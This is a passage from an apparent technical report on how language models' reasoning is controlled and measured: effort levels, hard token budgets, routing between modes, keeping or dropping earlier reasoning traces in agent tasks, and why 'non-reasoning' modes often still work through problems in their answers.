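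K3 has no setting that turns reasoning off. According to its model card, quoted by SemiAnalysis, K3 "always has thinking enabled", so the lowest setting is low effort. When K3 launched in July 2026, it used max effort by default, and Kimi (2026) promised low and high settings in later updates. The earliest published scores for K3 are therefore probably max-effort scores, even where the tester didn't state a level.

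### Cutting the trace short

A learned effort level influences how long a model tends to reason, but a single trace can still run much longer than expected. With a hard budget, software outside the model enforces a limit.

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has such a budget in addition to its learned modes, which are off, medium and regular. NVIDIA taught the medium mode by fine-tuning on traces that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had written at medium effort, and then used that mode for about 2.5% of the prompts in reinforcement learning. In Raschka's account, the hard budget works as follows:

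1. The user sets a limit on the length of the trace.
2. Near the limit, the software asks the model to finish its trace.
3. If the model doesn't write the closing marker, the software inserts it.
4. The model continues from there and writes its final answer.

A model trained only on complete traces might cope badly with step 4, since it has never had to answer from a partial derivation. NVIDIA therefore cut regular traces at random points, added the closing marker, and kept the original final answers as the text to imitate. It left the inserted marker out of the training loss, so the model learned how to answer after an interruption without learning to stop at random points. The drawback is that the kept answer may depend on steps that the cut removed, in which case the model is learning to guess.

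Qwen3 has a similar forced stop. When the trace reaches the limit, the software ends it and inserts an instruction to stop thinking and answer. Alibaba reports that it never trained the model to answer from an incomplete trace, and that this ability appeared after Thinking Mode Fusion. One plausible explanation is that the model had by then learned to answer after both full and empty traces, and an incomplete trace lies between the two.

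Budgets and effort levels can work together. The level influences how the model uses its tokens, and the budget limits how many it can use in the trace. Most services also have a separate general limit on the length of a reply. The model can still answer after its trace reaches the budget, but a reply that reaches the general limit may end before the answer begins. Thinking Machines therefore warns that higher effort may need a higher general limit.

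### Leaving the choice to a router or the model

Users often can't tell in advance whether a question needs reasoning, so some developers have tried to automate the choice. According to *Exstill* (2026), GPT-5 launched with a router that sent each request to either a fast model or a deeper reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity and the tools it needed. This design again uses separate weights, but software picks the model and both models have the same product name. By July 2026, Raschka could no longer find the automatic mode in the interface and suspected that OpenAI had removed it because it didn't work well enough.

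With Anthropic's adaptive thinking, the model determines how much it reasons on each request. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a study that used Claude Opus 5.5, reports that users can't set a token budget for this reasoning. They can only change the effort level (medium by default) and limit the total length of the reply, including the reasoning.

Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HRBench*, tested how well automatic choice works. They used six hybrid models, from 2 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, and five sets of questions on mathematics, science and programming. The main comparison covered three strategies that need no extra training:

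- **Prompting:** the system prompt tells the model to judge the difficulty of the problem and reason as much as it needs.
- **Routing:** the model first classifies the problem in a short separate call, with reasoning off or at low effort, and then solves it in the mode it chose.
- **Retrying:** the model first answers without reasoning. If its token probabilities show too much uncertainty, the software starts again with reasoning on and counts the tokens from both attempts.

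The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with full reasoning on every question.

| Model | Reasoning off or minimal | Prompting | Routing | Retrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | +6.9 | +1.4 | +2.2 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.5 | +6.7 | +3.2 | +4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | −11.9 | −3.5 | −7.2 | +0.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −24.5 | −5.2 | −12.3 | −7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −3.7 | +7.3 | +1.5 | +8.4 |
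| Kimi-K2.5 | −1.6 | +6.9 | +3.9 | +0.6 |

On Qwen3.5-9B, prompting also used 24% fewer tokens than full reasoning and routing used 13% fewer, while retrying used about 30% more. Ning and colleagues conclude that prompting consistently gives the best balance of accuracy and token use, but their results for other models are less consistent. Prompting cut token use by 80% on gpt-oss-20B and 39% on Seed-OSS-36B but lowered accuracy on both. On the smallest model, it used 10% more tokens than full reasoning.

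The gains may also come partly from a weak baseline. Qwen3.5-9B solved only 21.6% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test, with full reasoning, compared with 35.9% with reasoning off. Replies were limited to 32,768 tokens, and the average reply with full reasoning was about half that long, so some attempts probably ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. If so, any strategy that shortens the reasoning would score higher just by finishing more often. Prompting also gave the model new instructions, which may have helped in ways unrelated to the choice of mode.

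Ning and colleagues went on to train the 9-billion-parameter model to choose better. For reinforcement learning they used this reward:

R = correct × [1 + 0.5 × max(0, 1 − t / t_ref)]

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, t is the number of tokens used, and t_ref is the number used with full reasoning. Only correct answers get the bonus for using fewer tokens. A router trained this way used 65% fewer tokens than the untrained router, and its accuracy was half a point higher. The solving model's weights didn't change, so the whole saving came from choosing different modes. Besides full reasoning and none, the router could choose a capped reasoning trace. It probably did so often, since it averaged 7,100 tokens on the AIME problems, well below the averages for full reasoning (23,100) and for reasoning off (12,800).

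HRBench doesn't compare these strategies with a random choice of mode, an important gap because a random mixture would also save tokens. Sun and colleagues did make this comparison and found that models choosing an effort level from the task description did no better overall than random allocation.

A better method was to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if an external check showed that the first attempt had failed. This matched or beat using the highest effort every time, for every model and benchmark tested. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%. Some of the gain probably comes from the second attempt at each failed task, which a model always run at the highest effort did not get. The method also needs a reliable way to check answers, which many real uses lack.

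### "High" has no common scale

Developers use the same few words for their effort levels, but the words sit at different points in each model's range.

| Model | Reasoning levels below "high" | Levels above "high" |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Low, medium | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low, medium | Extra-high, max |
| Inkling | Minimal, low, medium | Extra-high |
| Kimi K3 | Low | Max |
| DeepSeek V4 | None | Max |
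| GLM-5.2 | None | Max |

"High" is the top reasoning setting for gpt-oss but the lowest for GLM-5.2 with reasoning on. Running every model at its top setting doesn't produce a common scale either. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of biology tasks, ran 13 models at "maximum thinking effort", which meant extra-high for GPT 5.5, max for GPT-5.6 Sol, high for the Gemini models and a budget of 63,999 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5.

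Test settings can also differ between modes in ways the mode names don't show. When DeepSeek tested V4 on knowledge and reasoning questions, it set the context window to 8,000 tokens for Non-think, 128,000 for Think High and 384,000 for Think Max. The score differences therefore reflect the size of the context window as well as how the model had learned to behave in each mode.

Names for effort levels don't reliably mean the same thing across models from one company, either. *Exstill* cites an Anthropic result in which Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score on a software engineering benchmark while using 76% fewer output tokens.

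An evaluator should therefore treat "high" as an instruction that one model has learned to follow. The label can show that a model was set to reason more in one run than in another, but not that two developers' models reasoned equally. The number of tokens each model wrote is better evidence for that comparison, although equal numbers don't mean equal computation when the models differ in size.

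## What happens to the reasoning trace over several turns and tool calls?

The settings in the previous section control how a model writes one trace. An agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) may write hundreds. It reasons, calls a tool such as a search engine, reads the result and reasons again. The harness builds a new prompt for each step and can include the earlier traces or leave them out. Two runs of the same model at the same effort level can therefore use very different prompts.

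A step here means one call to the model. A turn runs from a user's message to the model's final reply and can contain many steps.

### Interleaved, preserved and turn-level thinking

Z.ai's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes three features of its model:

- **Interleaved thinking:** the model writes a new trace before every reply and every tool call, so it can take each result into account.
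- **Preserved thinking:** earlier traces stay in the context across turns, and the model can reuse them instead of working everything out again. GLM-5 does this automatically in coding tasks.
- **Turn-level thinking:** the on-off switch applies to each request separately. A user can turn reasoning off to rename a file and back on to find a bug.

A model can have interleaved thinking without preserved thinking. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) reports that with the default prompt formats of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, the model reasons each time, but the software removes its earlier reasoning from the prompt. Z.ai credits Anthropic's Claude with introducing interleaved thinking and says that Claude has also preserved its reasoning traces since Opus 4.5.

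### One task, with and without the earlier traces

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a meeting with Ana and Ben next week, on any day but Friday. The request and the tool descriptions take 1,000 tokens. Each reasoning trace takes 800 tokens, each tool call 50 and each result 150. The table only summarizes the traces.

| Step | Model writes | Tool returns | Model reads if traces are kept | Model reads if traces are dropped |
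|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trace: Friday is out, so check Ana first. Call: Ana's calendar | Free Tuesday, Thursday, Friday | Request (1,000 tokens) | Request (1,000 tokens) |
| 2 | Trace: that leaves Tuesday or Thursday. Call: Ben's calendar | Free Monday, Thursday | Request, trace 1, call 1, result 1 (2,000) | Request, call 1, result 1 (1,200) |
| 3 | Trace: Thursday suits both. Call: book Thursday | Booked | Request, traces 1 and 2, both calls and results (3,000) | Request, both calls and results (1,400) |

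*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer MiniMax, expresses the difference as a formula. At each step, the model produces a trace r and an action a, and the tool returns an output o. The harness adds (r, a, o) to the history H if it keeps traces, and only (a, o) if it drops them.

In this example the loss is small, because at step 3 the model can still read both calendars and the rule about Friday, and only has to repeat a short deduction. A debugging agent that has spent 20 steps ruling out explanations may lose more, because its conclusions might appear only in the traces.

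Keeping every trace also makes the input much longer. At the same sizes, the model would read 50,000 tokens at step 50 with traces and 10,800 without. Over all 50 steps, the totals would be about 1.3 million and 295,000 input tokens. The comparison assumes that new traces stay the same length, which may not hold if the model has to redo its earlier work.

A single-question test can't detect any of this. Before the first answer there are no earlier traces to keep or drop, so both settings produce the same prompt, as in the first row of the table. A model could get the same score under both settings on a mathematics test, but very different scores on a long task.

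### How a trace gets back to the model

A model has no memory of its own between steps, so it can continue from a trace only if something puts that trace back into its context. This is easy with an open model, because the harness can copy the text into the next prompt, but harder when the developer hides the trace.

OpenAI gives two reasons for hiding the reasoning trace. The company wants the model to write its reasoning in unaltered form, so it doesn't train the trace to comply with its policies or users' preferences, and it doesn't want to show users text that hasn't had this training. The second reason is to keep traces from competitors, who could train on them much as DeepSeek trained small models on R1's output.

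OpenAI's Responses API, the interface it recommends to developers, offers two ways to continue from a hidden trace. The harness can send the ID of the previous response, and OpenAI's servers restore the reasoning. Customers who don't want OpenAI to store their data can instead pass the returned items back on each turn, including the encrypted reasoning. Goedecke regards hiding the reasoning as the interface's real purpose, in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API is to help them hide reasoning traces*.

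When a service returns both a readable summary and an encrypted trace, the harness has to send back the complete block, because the summary can't replace the trace. Many harnesses don't do this. Soon after launching its M2 model, MiniMax (2025) complained that users were getting poor results because their software left out the earlier thinking. It blamed OpenAI's older and widely used Chat Completions interface, which has no way to send reasoning back, and applications that omitted the traces even when the interface they used accepted them.

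Encryption also ties a trace to one company. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, point out that routing services usually delete the whole reasoning history when they move a conversation from one provider to another. They also report that OpenAI recommends carrying traces forward and Google warns of worse results without them, while DeepSeek advises discarding them. They list Anthropic as removing traces from old turns, which probably describes its older models, given what Z.ai reports about Opus 4.5. Despite DeepSeek's general advice, its V4 Flash model keeps earlier reasoning when it is calling tools, according to *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026).

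In Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, a setting called reasoning_history controls how much earlier reasoning goes back to the model. At step 3 of the meeting task, its options would work like this:

- **none:** the model gets neither earlier trace.
- **last:** it gets only trace 2. UK AISI suggests this option for keeping reasoning from filling the context window.
- **all:** it gets traces 1 and 2.
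- **auto:** Inspect chooses. This is the default, so a log that records only "auto" doesn't tell a reader which traces the model received.

### What developers gain by keeping traces

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on Tau-Bench Retail, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. PromptHub reports that switching from Chat Completions to the Responses API, which lets the model reuse its earlier reasoning, raised the score by 4.3 points. MiniMax published comparisons for M2 on five benchmarks. The table shows all six comparisons, in percent, and each developer tested its own model.

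| Model | Benchmark | Traces dropped | Traces kept | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Tau-Bench Retail (customer service) | 73.9 | 78.2 | 4.3 |
| MiniMax-M2 | Tau² (customer service) | 64 | 87 | 23 |
| MiniMax-M2 | BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 31.4 | 44.0 | 12.6 |
| MiniMax-M2 | GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 67.9 | 75.7 | 7.8 |
| MiniMax-M2 | xBench (agent tasks) | 66.0 | 72.0 | 6.0 |
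| MiniMax-M2 | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 67.2 | 69.4 | 2.2 |

MiniMax gave no margins of error, and it published the figures in a post urging customers to return traces. Its later report describes particularly large gains on web research and software engineering but gives no numbers. The earlier figures support the claim about web research but not the one about software engineering, since bug fixing had the smallest gain of the five.

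The largest published effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a model has to discover by playing. The benchmark's official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises old material. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning.

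ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, defended its harness. The Decoder reports its reply that official scores leave out provider-specific features so that comparisons are fair. It has since added a second harness that preserves reasoning and uses compaction, and its testing policy treats the two as answers to different questions. The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* show how much the choice matters, even to a conclusion about reasoning effort:

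| Effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from low to max effort more than tripled the score in the standard harness but made almost no difference in the one that kept the reasoning, partly because there was little room left for improvement. Keeping the reasoning was also cheaper at every effort level ($17,332 against $26,098 at max), even though each trace makes the history longer. The test is independent, but it too combines preserved reasoning with compaction.

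### Some models barely notice

Li and colleagues isolated the effect of the traces more cleanly. They ran eight open models on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which test whether a model calls the right tools in the right order. Five models attempted 794 tasks and three attempted 200, with three runs per setting. The harness either kept all traces or deleted those from earlier turns. It always kept the current turn's traces because some providers reject requests without them.

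| Model | Traces kept | Earlier turns' traces deleted | Cost of deletion, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% | 51.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% | 16.5 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% | 1.3 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% | −3.1 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% | −3.9 |

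Size doesn't explain the pattern, since two of the three models with 32 billion parameters lost 51.3 and 1.3 points and the third gained 0.2. Differences in training may explain it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to reuse reasoning from earlier turns, whereas Qwen3's standard format removes it, so a Qwen3 model normally works without its old traces. Li and colleagues also suspect training but didn't test it. Baichuan fell to 3 successes in 573 sessions, which looks more like a failure to handle the altered format than the loss of a few facts. In one session it made a single call and then stopped.

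A model can also need more tool calls without its traces and still get the same score. On one task, Qwen3-8B succeeded with 6 tool calls when it had its traces and with 410 when it didn't. Deleting the traces partway through a session, as a router might, raised the share of sessions in which R1-Distill-14B repeated an identical call from 16.8% to 66.4%.

The Qwen3 result is unsettled. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) also used BFCL's multi-turn tasks and found that keeping traces improved Qwen3-8B by roughly 3% to 5%. For the same model, Li and colleagues' 95% interval for the effect of deleting traces runs from a 2.2-point loss to a 3.2-point gain. Differences in the harness or prompt format could explain the discrepancy.

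MiniMax's much larger losses don't contradict these findings either, because MiniMax removed earlier traces before every call to the model, including those from the turn in progress. Li and colleagues removed them only from finished turns, so the model lost less unfinished work.

### When an old trace is worth keeping

Mouseli and Moayedi measured the benefit of writing a trace separately from the benefit of keeping it. Their agents moved files, some of them locked. Background events showed that a file's lock had changed but not its new state, which an agent could always work out from the visible history. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rules on 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file. Writing a fresh trace at each step cut that rate by 20.9 percentage points, and keeping the old traces as well cut it by only another 0.5, within the margin of error. But in episodes twice as long,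 with 16 steps, keeping the old traces cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

Old reasoning can also mislead a model. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B's last note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then an event locked the file. When the model answered without new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases if it could see its earlier notes and in 10 if it couldn't. Old reasoning may also be a risk in conversation. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* tested Qwen3.8-Flash on four kinds of dialogue, and keeping earlier reasoning lowered its average score on three of them and raised it on the fourth, bargaining.

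Whether an agent can lose its earlier reasoning without harm seems to depend on whether the useful conclusions exist anywhere else. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 260 office, web, security and coding tasks. After each step, their software deleted about 80% of the blocks in the new trace, choosing those whose wording was most predictable to another model. Average reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718, and input tokens fell by a quarter. In smaller controlled tests, deleting the latest reasoning lowered the score, but not when the agent had already written the resulting code to a file.

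An evaluator who doesn't know how removing earlier reasoning will affect a model can run the same tasks with that reasoning kept and with it removed. Li and colleagues suggest 200 tasks per setting, which takes about a day on two processors. The margin of error at that size is almost 10 points, so the test can detect a collapse like Baichuan's but not a difference like the 4.3 points OpenAI measured for GPT-5. Their full design, with 794 tasks run three times in each setting, narrowed the margin to just under 3 points for the Qwen3 models.

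## When is a model or mode really non-reasoning?

Evaluators can't always find out whether a developer trained a model to write a trace, and what they grade is a set of particular replies, so they also rely on other signs. Four criteria are in common use:

- **Training:** the developer trained the model to write a separate trace.
- **Output:** the reply comes with a separate trace, or a summary of one.
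- **Setting:** the model has a control for reasoning, and the tester has turned it on.
- **Usage:** the service reports that the model spent reasoning tokens on this request.

Llama-3.1-8B fails all four. Many current models pass some and fail others, partly because training is fixed while the other three can change from one request to the next.

| Case | Trained to write a trace? | Separate trace in the reply? | Reasoning setting | Reasoning tokens |
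|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, easy question | Yes | Sometimes none | High | Can be 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, told to answer at once | Yes | No | Low (has no "off") | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, tester asks for "none" | Yes | Summary on request | Stays on | Normally above 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, lowest setting | Yes | Notes between tool calls | No "off" | Few |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking mode | Yes | Empty | Off | 0 |

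### Always-on models and zero-token replies

According to UK AISI, GPT-5.6 treats the effort level as an upper limit. It may use no reasoning tokens on a question that looks easy, even at a high level. A test run labelled "high" can therefore include answers given without reasoning. An easy test will probably include more of them than a hard one.

The opposite mismatch occurs when a tester asks for no reasoning and gets some. In Inspect, the value "none" has different effects on different models:

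- GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 stop reasoning.
- GPT-6 Astra returns an error.
- Claude Opus 5.5 goes on reasoning at its default effort, because Inspect simply leaves the setting out.
- Gemini Pro models also go on reasoning, and Inspect logs a warning.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 skips the reasoning at the start but writes short progress notes between tool calls, which come back labelled as reasoning.

Sonnet's lowest setting is thus close to direct answering on a single question without tools, but not on an agent task. The original Grok 4 reasons but doesn't accept an effort setting, so a tester who classified models by whether they have one would wrongly label it non-reasoning.

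A model whose reasoning can't be turned off can still give direct answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026; "CoT" is short for chain of thought) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra ran at low effort and was asked in the system prompt to answer immediately. The service reported zero reasoning tokens on all 71,000 samples.

Usage is the most informative of the four criteria for a particular reply, and testers can check it afterwards. But the count covers only the separate trace, not any working in the answer itself.

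### How Artificial Analysis labels variants

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, gives each effort level its own label, such as "GPT-5.5 (medium)" or "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max)". The labels show the setting, not how many tokens the model used, so some replies labeled "GPT-5.6 (high)" could have no reasoning trace.

The company also divides models into reasoning and non-reasoning ones, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the two groups different test conditions:

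| | Non-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature (randomness in picking tokens) | 0 | 0.6, unless the developer recommends another value |
| Maximum output | 16,384 tokens, or less if the model allows less | The most the developer allows |

The same document lists identical conditions, including temperature settings, as a principle. The exception is reasonable because a long reasoning trace needs a higher output limit, but it means that the label affects the score. If a hybrid model ran once under each label, the two runs would differ in temperature and output limit as well as in reasoning.

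### Does Qwen3 stop reasoning when told to?

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a hybrid model's non-thinking mode answers directly. It compared Qwen3-8B in both modes with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older direct-answer model from Alibaba. Each cell gives accuracy and average length in tokens.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | Qwen3-8B, thinking |
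|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7%, 1,729 | 24%, 4,062 | 63%, 11,395 |
| MATH-500 | 60%, 703 | 83%, 958 | 93%, 4,384 |
| GPQA | 30%, 775 | 48%, 1,365 | 59%, 7,451 |

Turning thinking off made replies much shorter and less accurate, but they were still longer than the older model's on every test and contained words typical of reasoning traces. On AIME, Wang and colleagues counted 184 uses of "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and similar words in non-thinking mode, compared with 12,184 in thinking mode and none from the older model. In one reply, Qwen3-8B left its trace empty, then interrupted its visible solution with "Wait — this is not correct" and reached a wrong answer.

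They also had another model, gpt-oss-20b, sort replies into three classes: no reasoning, reasoning inside the trace, and reasoning in the visible answer after an empty trace. It put 92% to 100% of the non-thinking replies in the last class, across three sizes of Qwen3 and all three tests. Wang and colleagues call this leakage. (Multimodal models leak too, as the section on images explains.)

The older model is a poor baseline, however, because Qwen3 is a newer generation with different training and might score higher and write more for reasons unrelated to leakage. The paper also reports two MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 60% in this comparison and 75% elsewhere, and using the higher one would shrink the gap from 23 points to 8.

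A second experiment deals with this problem. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a Qwen2.5-7B model on 80,000 examples each. One copy was trained only on replies with traces, one only on direct answers, and one on a mixture. The table gives their results on MATH-500.

| Training examples | Mode tested | Accuracy | Tokens | "Wait" and similar words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces only | Thinking | 86.7% | 4,341 | 99,149 |
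| Mixture | Thinking | 86.1% | 4,539 | 105,655 |
| Mixture | Non-thinking | 77.4% | 2,971 | 64,622 |
| Direct answers only | Non-thinking | 53.1% | 430 | 0 |

With thinking off, the hybrid wrote almost seven times as much as the model trained only on direct answers. It also used 61% as many of the telltale words as it did with thinking on. All three copies started from the same weights, so the most likely cause is the reasoning traces in the hybrid's training data.

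Two inconsistencies make these numbers less reliable. On AIME, the same comparison lists the hybrid's non-thinking mode at 5% with 854 tokens, which would mean hardly any leakage. The 5% is probably a copying error, because the paper gives exactly the same figures elsewhere for a model trained by a different recipe, and another table pairs this hybrid's thinking score with a non-thinking result of 23.3% and 5,744 tokens. On MATH-500, a hybrid trained on what appears to be the same mixture scores 63% with 1,086 tokens in a later table, perhaps because it started from a different checkpoint. Both MATH-500 token counts are well above 430, but they differ too much to give a firm estimate of the leakage.

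### Leakage or obedience?

The sample prompt in the paper includes the instruction to "reason step by step". A model that follows it will write steps in its reply even with thinking off, so some of what Wang and colleagues count as leakage may be instruction-following.

This objection applies mostly to the judge's verdicts, because the third class covers any chain of thought in the visible answer, whether or not the prompt asked for it. A check in a follow-up paper, *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), makes the verdicts even harder to interpret. The same judge returned "no reasoning" for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all three tests. The model's replies also contained none of the telltale words, and the researchers take this agreement as confirmation that their word count doesn't wrongly flag direct answers. Yet the model's AIME answers averaged 1,729 tokens, and it is hard to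 see what would fill them except working.

The judge found reasoning in 98% of Qwen3-8B's non-thinking answers to AIME problems, but in the run it assessed, those answers contained only 24 words like "wait" in total, so it wasn't just spotting such words either. It may have reacted to a general style, or to the empty trace at the start of a hybrid model's reply, which an ordinary instruct model's reply doesn't have.

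The prompt's request for steps is a much weaker explanation for the results of the experiment with three copies. If all three got the same request, it can account for the 430 tokens from the model trained on direct answers, but not for the hybrid's other 2,500 tokens or its 64,622 telltale words. So training on traces can change how a model writes with thinking off. How much this happens in the released Qwen3 models is less certain, because nobody outside Alibaba has a version of Qwen3-8B trained the same way without traces. An easier check would be to drop the request for steps from the prompt and see how much shorter the non-thinking replies become.

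### Reducing leakage can reduce accuracy

Wang and colleagues went on to look for training choices that keep the modes apart. Four of them shortened the non-thinking replies of a Qwen2.5-7B hybrid on MATH-500:

- **More data.** Going from 20,000 to 140,000 examples cut the average from 2,214 tokens to 776.
- **Different questions for each mode.** With 40,000 examples, this cut it from 1,438 to 943.
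- **More direct answers.** Two for every trace, instead of about one, cut it from 1,086 to 761.
- **Two phases.** Training on traces first and on the mixture afterwards, much as Alibaba did with Qwen3, cut it from 2,214 to 870 with 20,000 examples.

Some of the shorter replies were also worse. In the two-phase comparison, non-thinking accuracy fell from 60% to 47%, and the loss disappeared only with 140,000 examples. Using different questions for each mode lowered scores by six or seven points at two of the three data sizes.

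Their final recipe uses two phases and 140,000 examples. Compared with the original 80,000-example mixture, it cut non-thinking replies on MATH-500 from 1,086 tokens to 586 and the telltale words from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy stayed at about 63%. But on the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, non-thinking accuracy fell from 81% to 61% as replies shrank from 2,014 tokens to 957. The claim in the paper's summary that the recipe maintains accuracy in both modes is therefore true of MATH-500 but not of these MMLU subjects. The leaked text had apparently been helping the model reach the right answer, as one would expect from the argument about effective depth.

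### Giving each mode its own weights

*Path-Lock Expert* (April 2026) tries to separate the modes inside the network. A transformer layer has two main parts: attention, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token on its own. In an ordinary hybrid, both modes share everything. Wang and colleagues gave every layer two copies of the feed-forward network, one for each mode:

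h_out = h + MLP_r(norm(h))

Here h is a token's internal representation after attention, and r is 1 for thinking and 0 for non-thinking. The last mode flag in the prompt sets r, which stays fixed in every layer until the reply ends. Training on an example with a trace changes only the thinking copy and the shared parts, so traces can't directly change the non-thinking copy's weights. The model uses about 1.67 times as much memory, but the computation per token stays the same because only one copy runs.

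The researchers trained this design and an ordinary hybrid on the same data, starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The table compares their non-thinking modes.

| Test | Ordinary hybrid: accuracy, tokens | Separate copies: accuracy, tokens | "Wait" and similar words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 35.3%, 8,665 | 44.7%, 4,101 | 6.01 → 0.35 |
| MATH-500 | 83.3%, 1,040 | 82.4%, 702 | 0.15 → 0.05 |
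| GPQA Diamond | 46.0%, 2,514 | 45.9%, 736 | 5.34 → 0.23 |

Replies became shorter on all three tests. Accuracy rose only on AIME, by nine points, or about three problems out of 30. Thinking mode was hardly affected (61.3% on AIME, against 60.0%).

The separation was even cleaner when starting from a model without any instruction training. The non-thinking copy scored 64.5% on MATH-500 with 368 tokens, almost the same as a model trained only on direct answers (64.3% with 358 tokens). This comparison didn't include an ordinary hybrid, so it shows that separate weights can work but not that they are necessary.

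### No separate trace is not the same as no working

Even with separate weights, the non-thinking mode averaged 4,101 tokens per AIME problem. AIME answers are whole numbers of at most three digits, so almost all of that text must be intermediate work. The design removed most of the passages in which the model reconsidered its work, but the model still wrote out its derivations.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model the researchers started from, is a still clearer case. Alibaba released it as a non-thinking model. It writes no separate trace, has no reasoning setting and spends no reasoning tokens. Wang and colleagues nonetheless found that it reasons at length in its answers:

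| Model and mode | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 61.7% | 11,596 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.3% | 9,932 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with the non-thinking flag added | 56.7% | 7,950 |
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 20.7% | 4,636 |

The "non-thinking" release did about as well as the earlier hybrid with thinking on, and wrote nearly as much. (In another of the paper's runs, the hybrid's thinking mode reached 68% with 16,466 tokens.) An evaluator who used Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the direct-answer side of a comparison might conclude that reasoning makes no difference. The label could also lower the model's score, because Artificial Analysis would limit a non-reasoning model to 16,384 tokens. Its AIME replies average about 10,000 tokens, so some would probably hit that limit.

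Another experiment in *Path-Lock Expert* suggests how much visible working contributes to non-thinking accuracy. The researchers had a stronger model rewrite the non-thinking training examples as concise answers without reasoning. After training on these, non-thinking accuracy fell from 40.0% to 3.3% on AIME and from 80.8% to 64.3% on MATH-500. They ran this test to rule out a different explanation for their gains, but the simplest explanation for the drop is that the model stopped writing out its steps. The paper is inconsistent about which checkpoint these runs started from, so part of the drop may have another cause.

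"Non-reasoning" can therefore describe two different conditions. In the first, the model writes no separate trace but may work through the problem in its answer. Most non-thinking modes work this way, and the NoThinking study tested this condition (see the section on fair comparisons). In the second, the model writes no intermediate text at all. Most published "non-reasoning" scores come from the first condition, so they don't measure what a model can work out without writing.

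### Answer-only tests

To measure that, researchers use answer-only tests. They turn reasoning off or, if they can't, instruct the model to begin with the answer. They then check that the reply contains only the answer and that the service reports no reasoning tokens. On the greatest-common-divisor problem from the first section, the whole output would be "21".

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, reports such tests on several leading models in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems this way, and 51% when the prompt ended with filler, such as a row of numbers counting up from 1. Earlier studies had found no benefit from filler in models released before 2024.

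Filler gives the layers more positions at which to compute something before the answer is due. It can't store intermediate results as a trace does, because it contains no information about the problem and the model doesn't write it. It also doesn't lengthen the chain of consecutive steps, because the network processes the whole prompt in parallel. The gain suggests that newer models have learned to use the extra positions.

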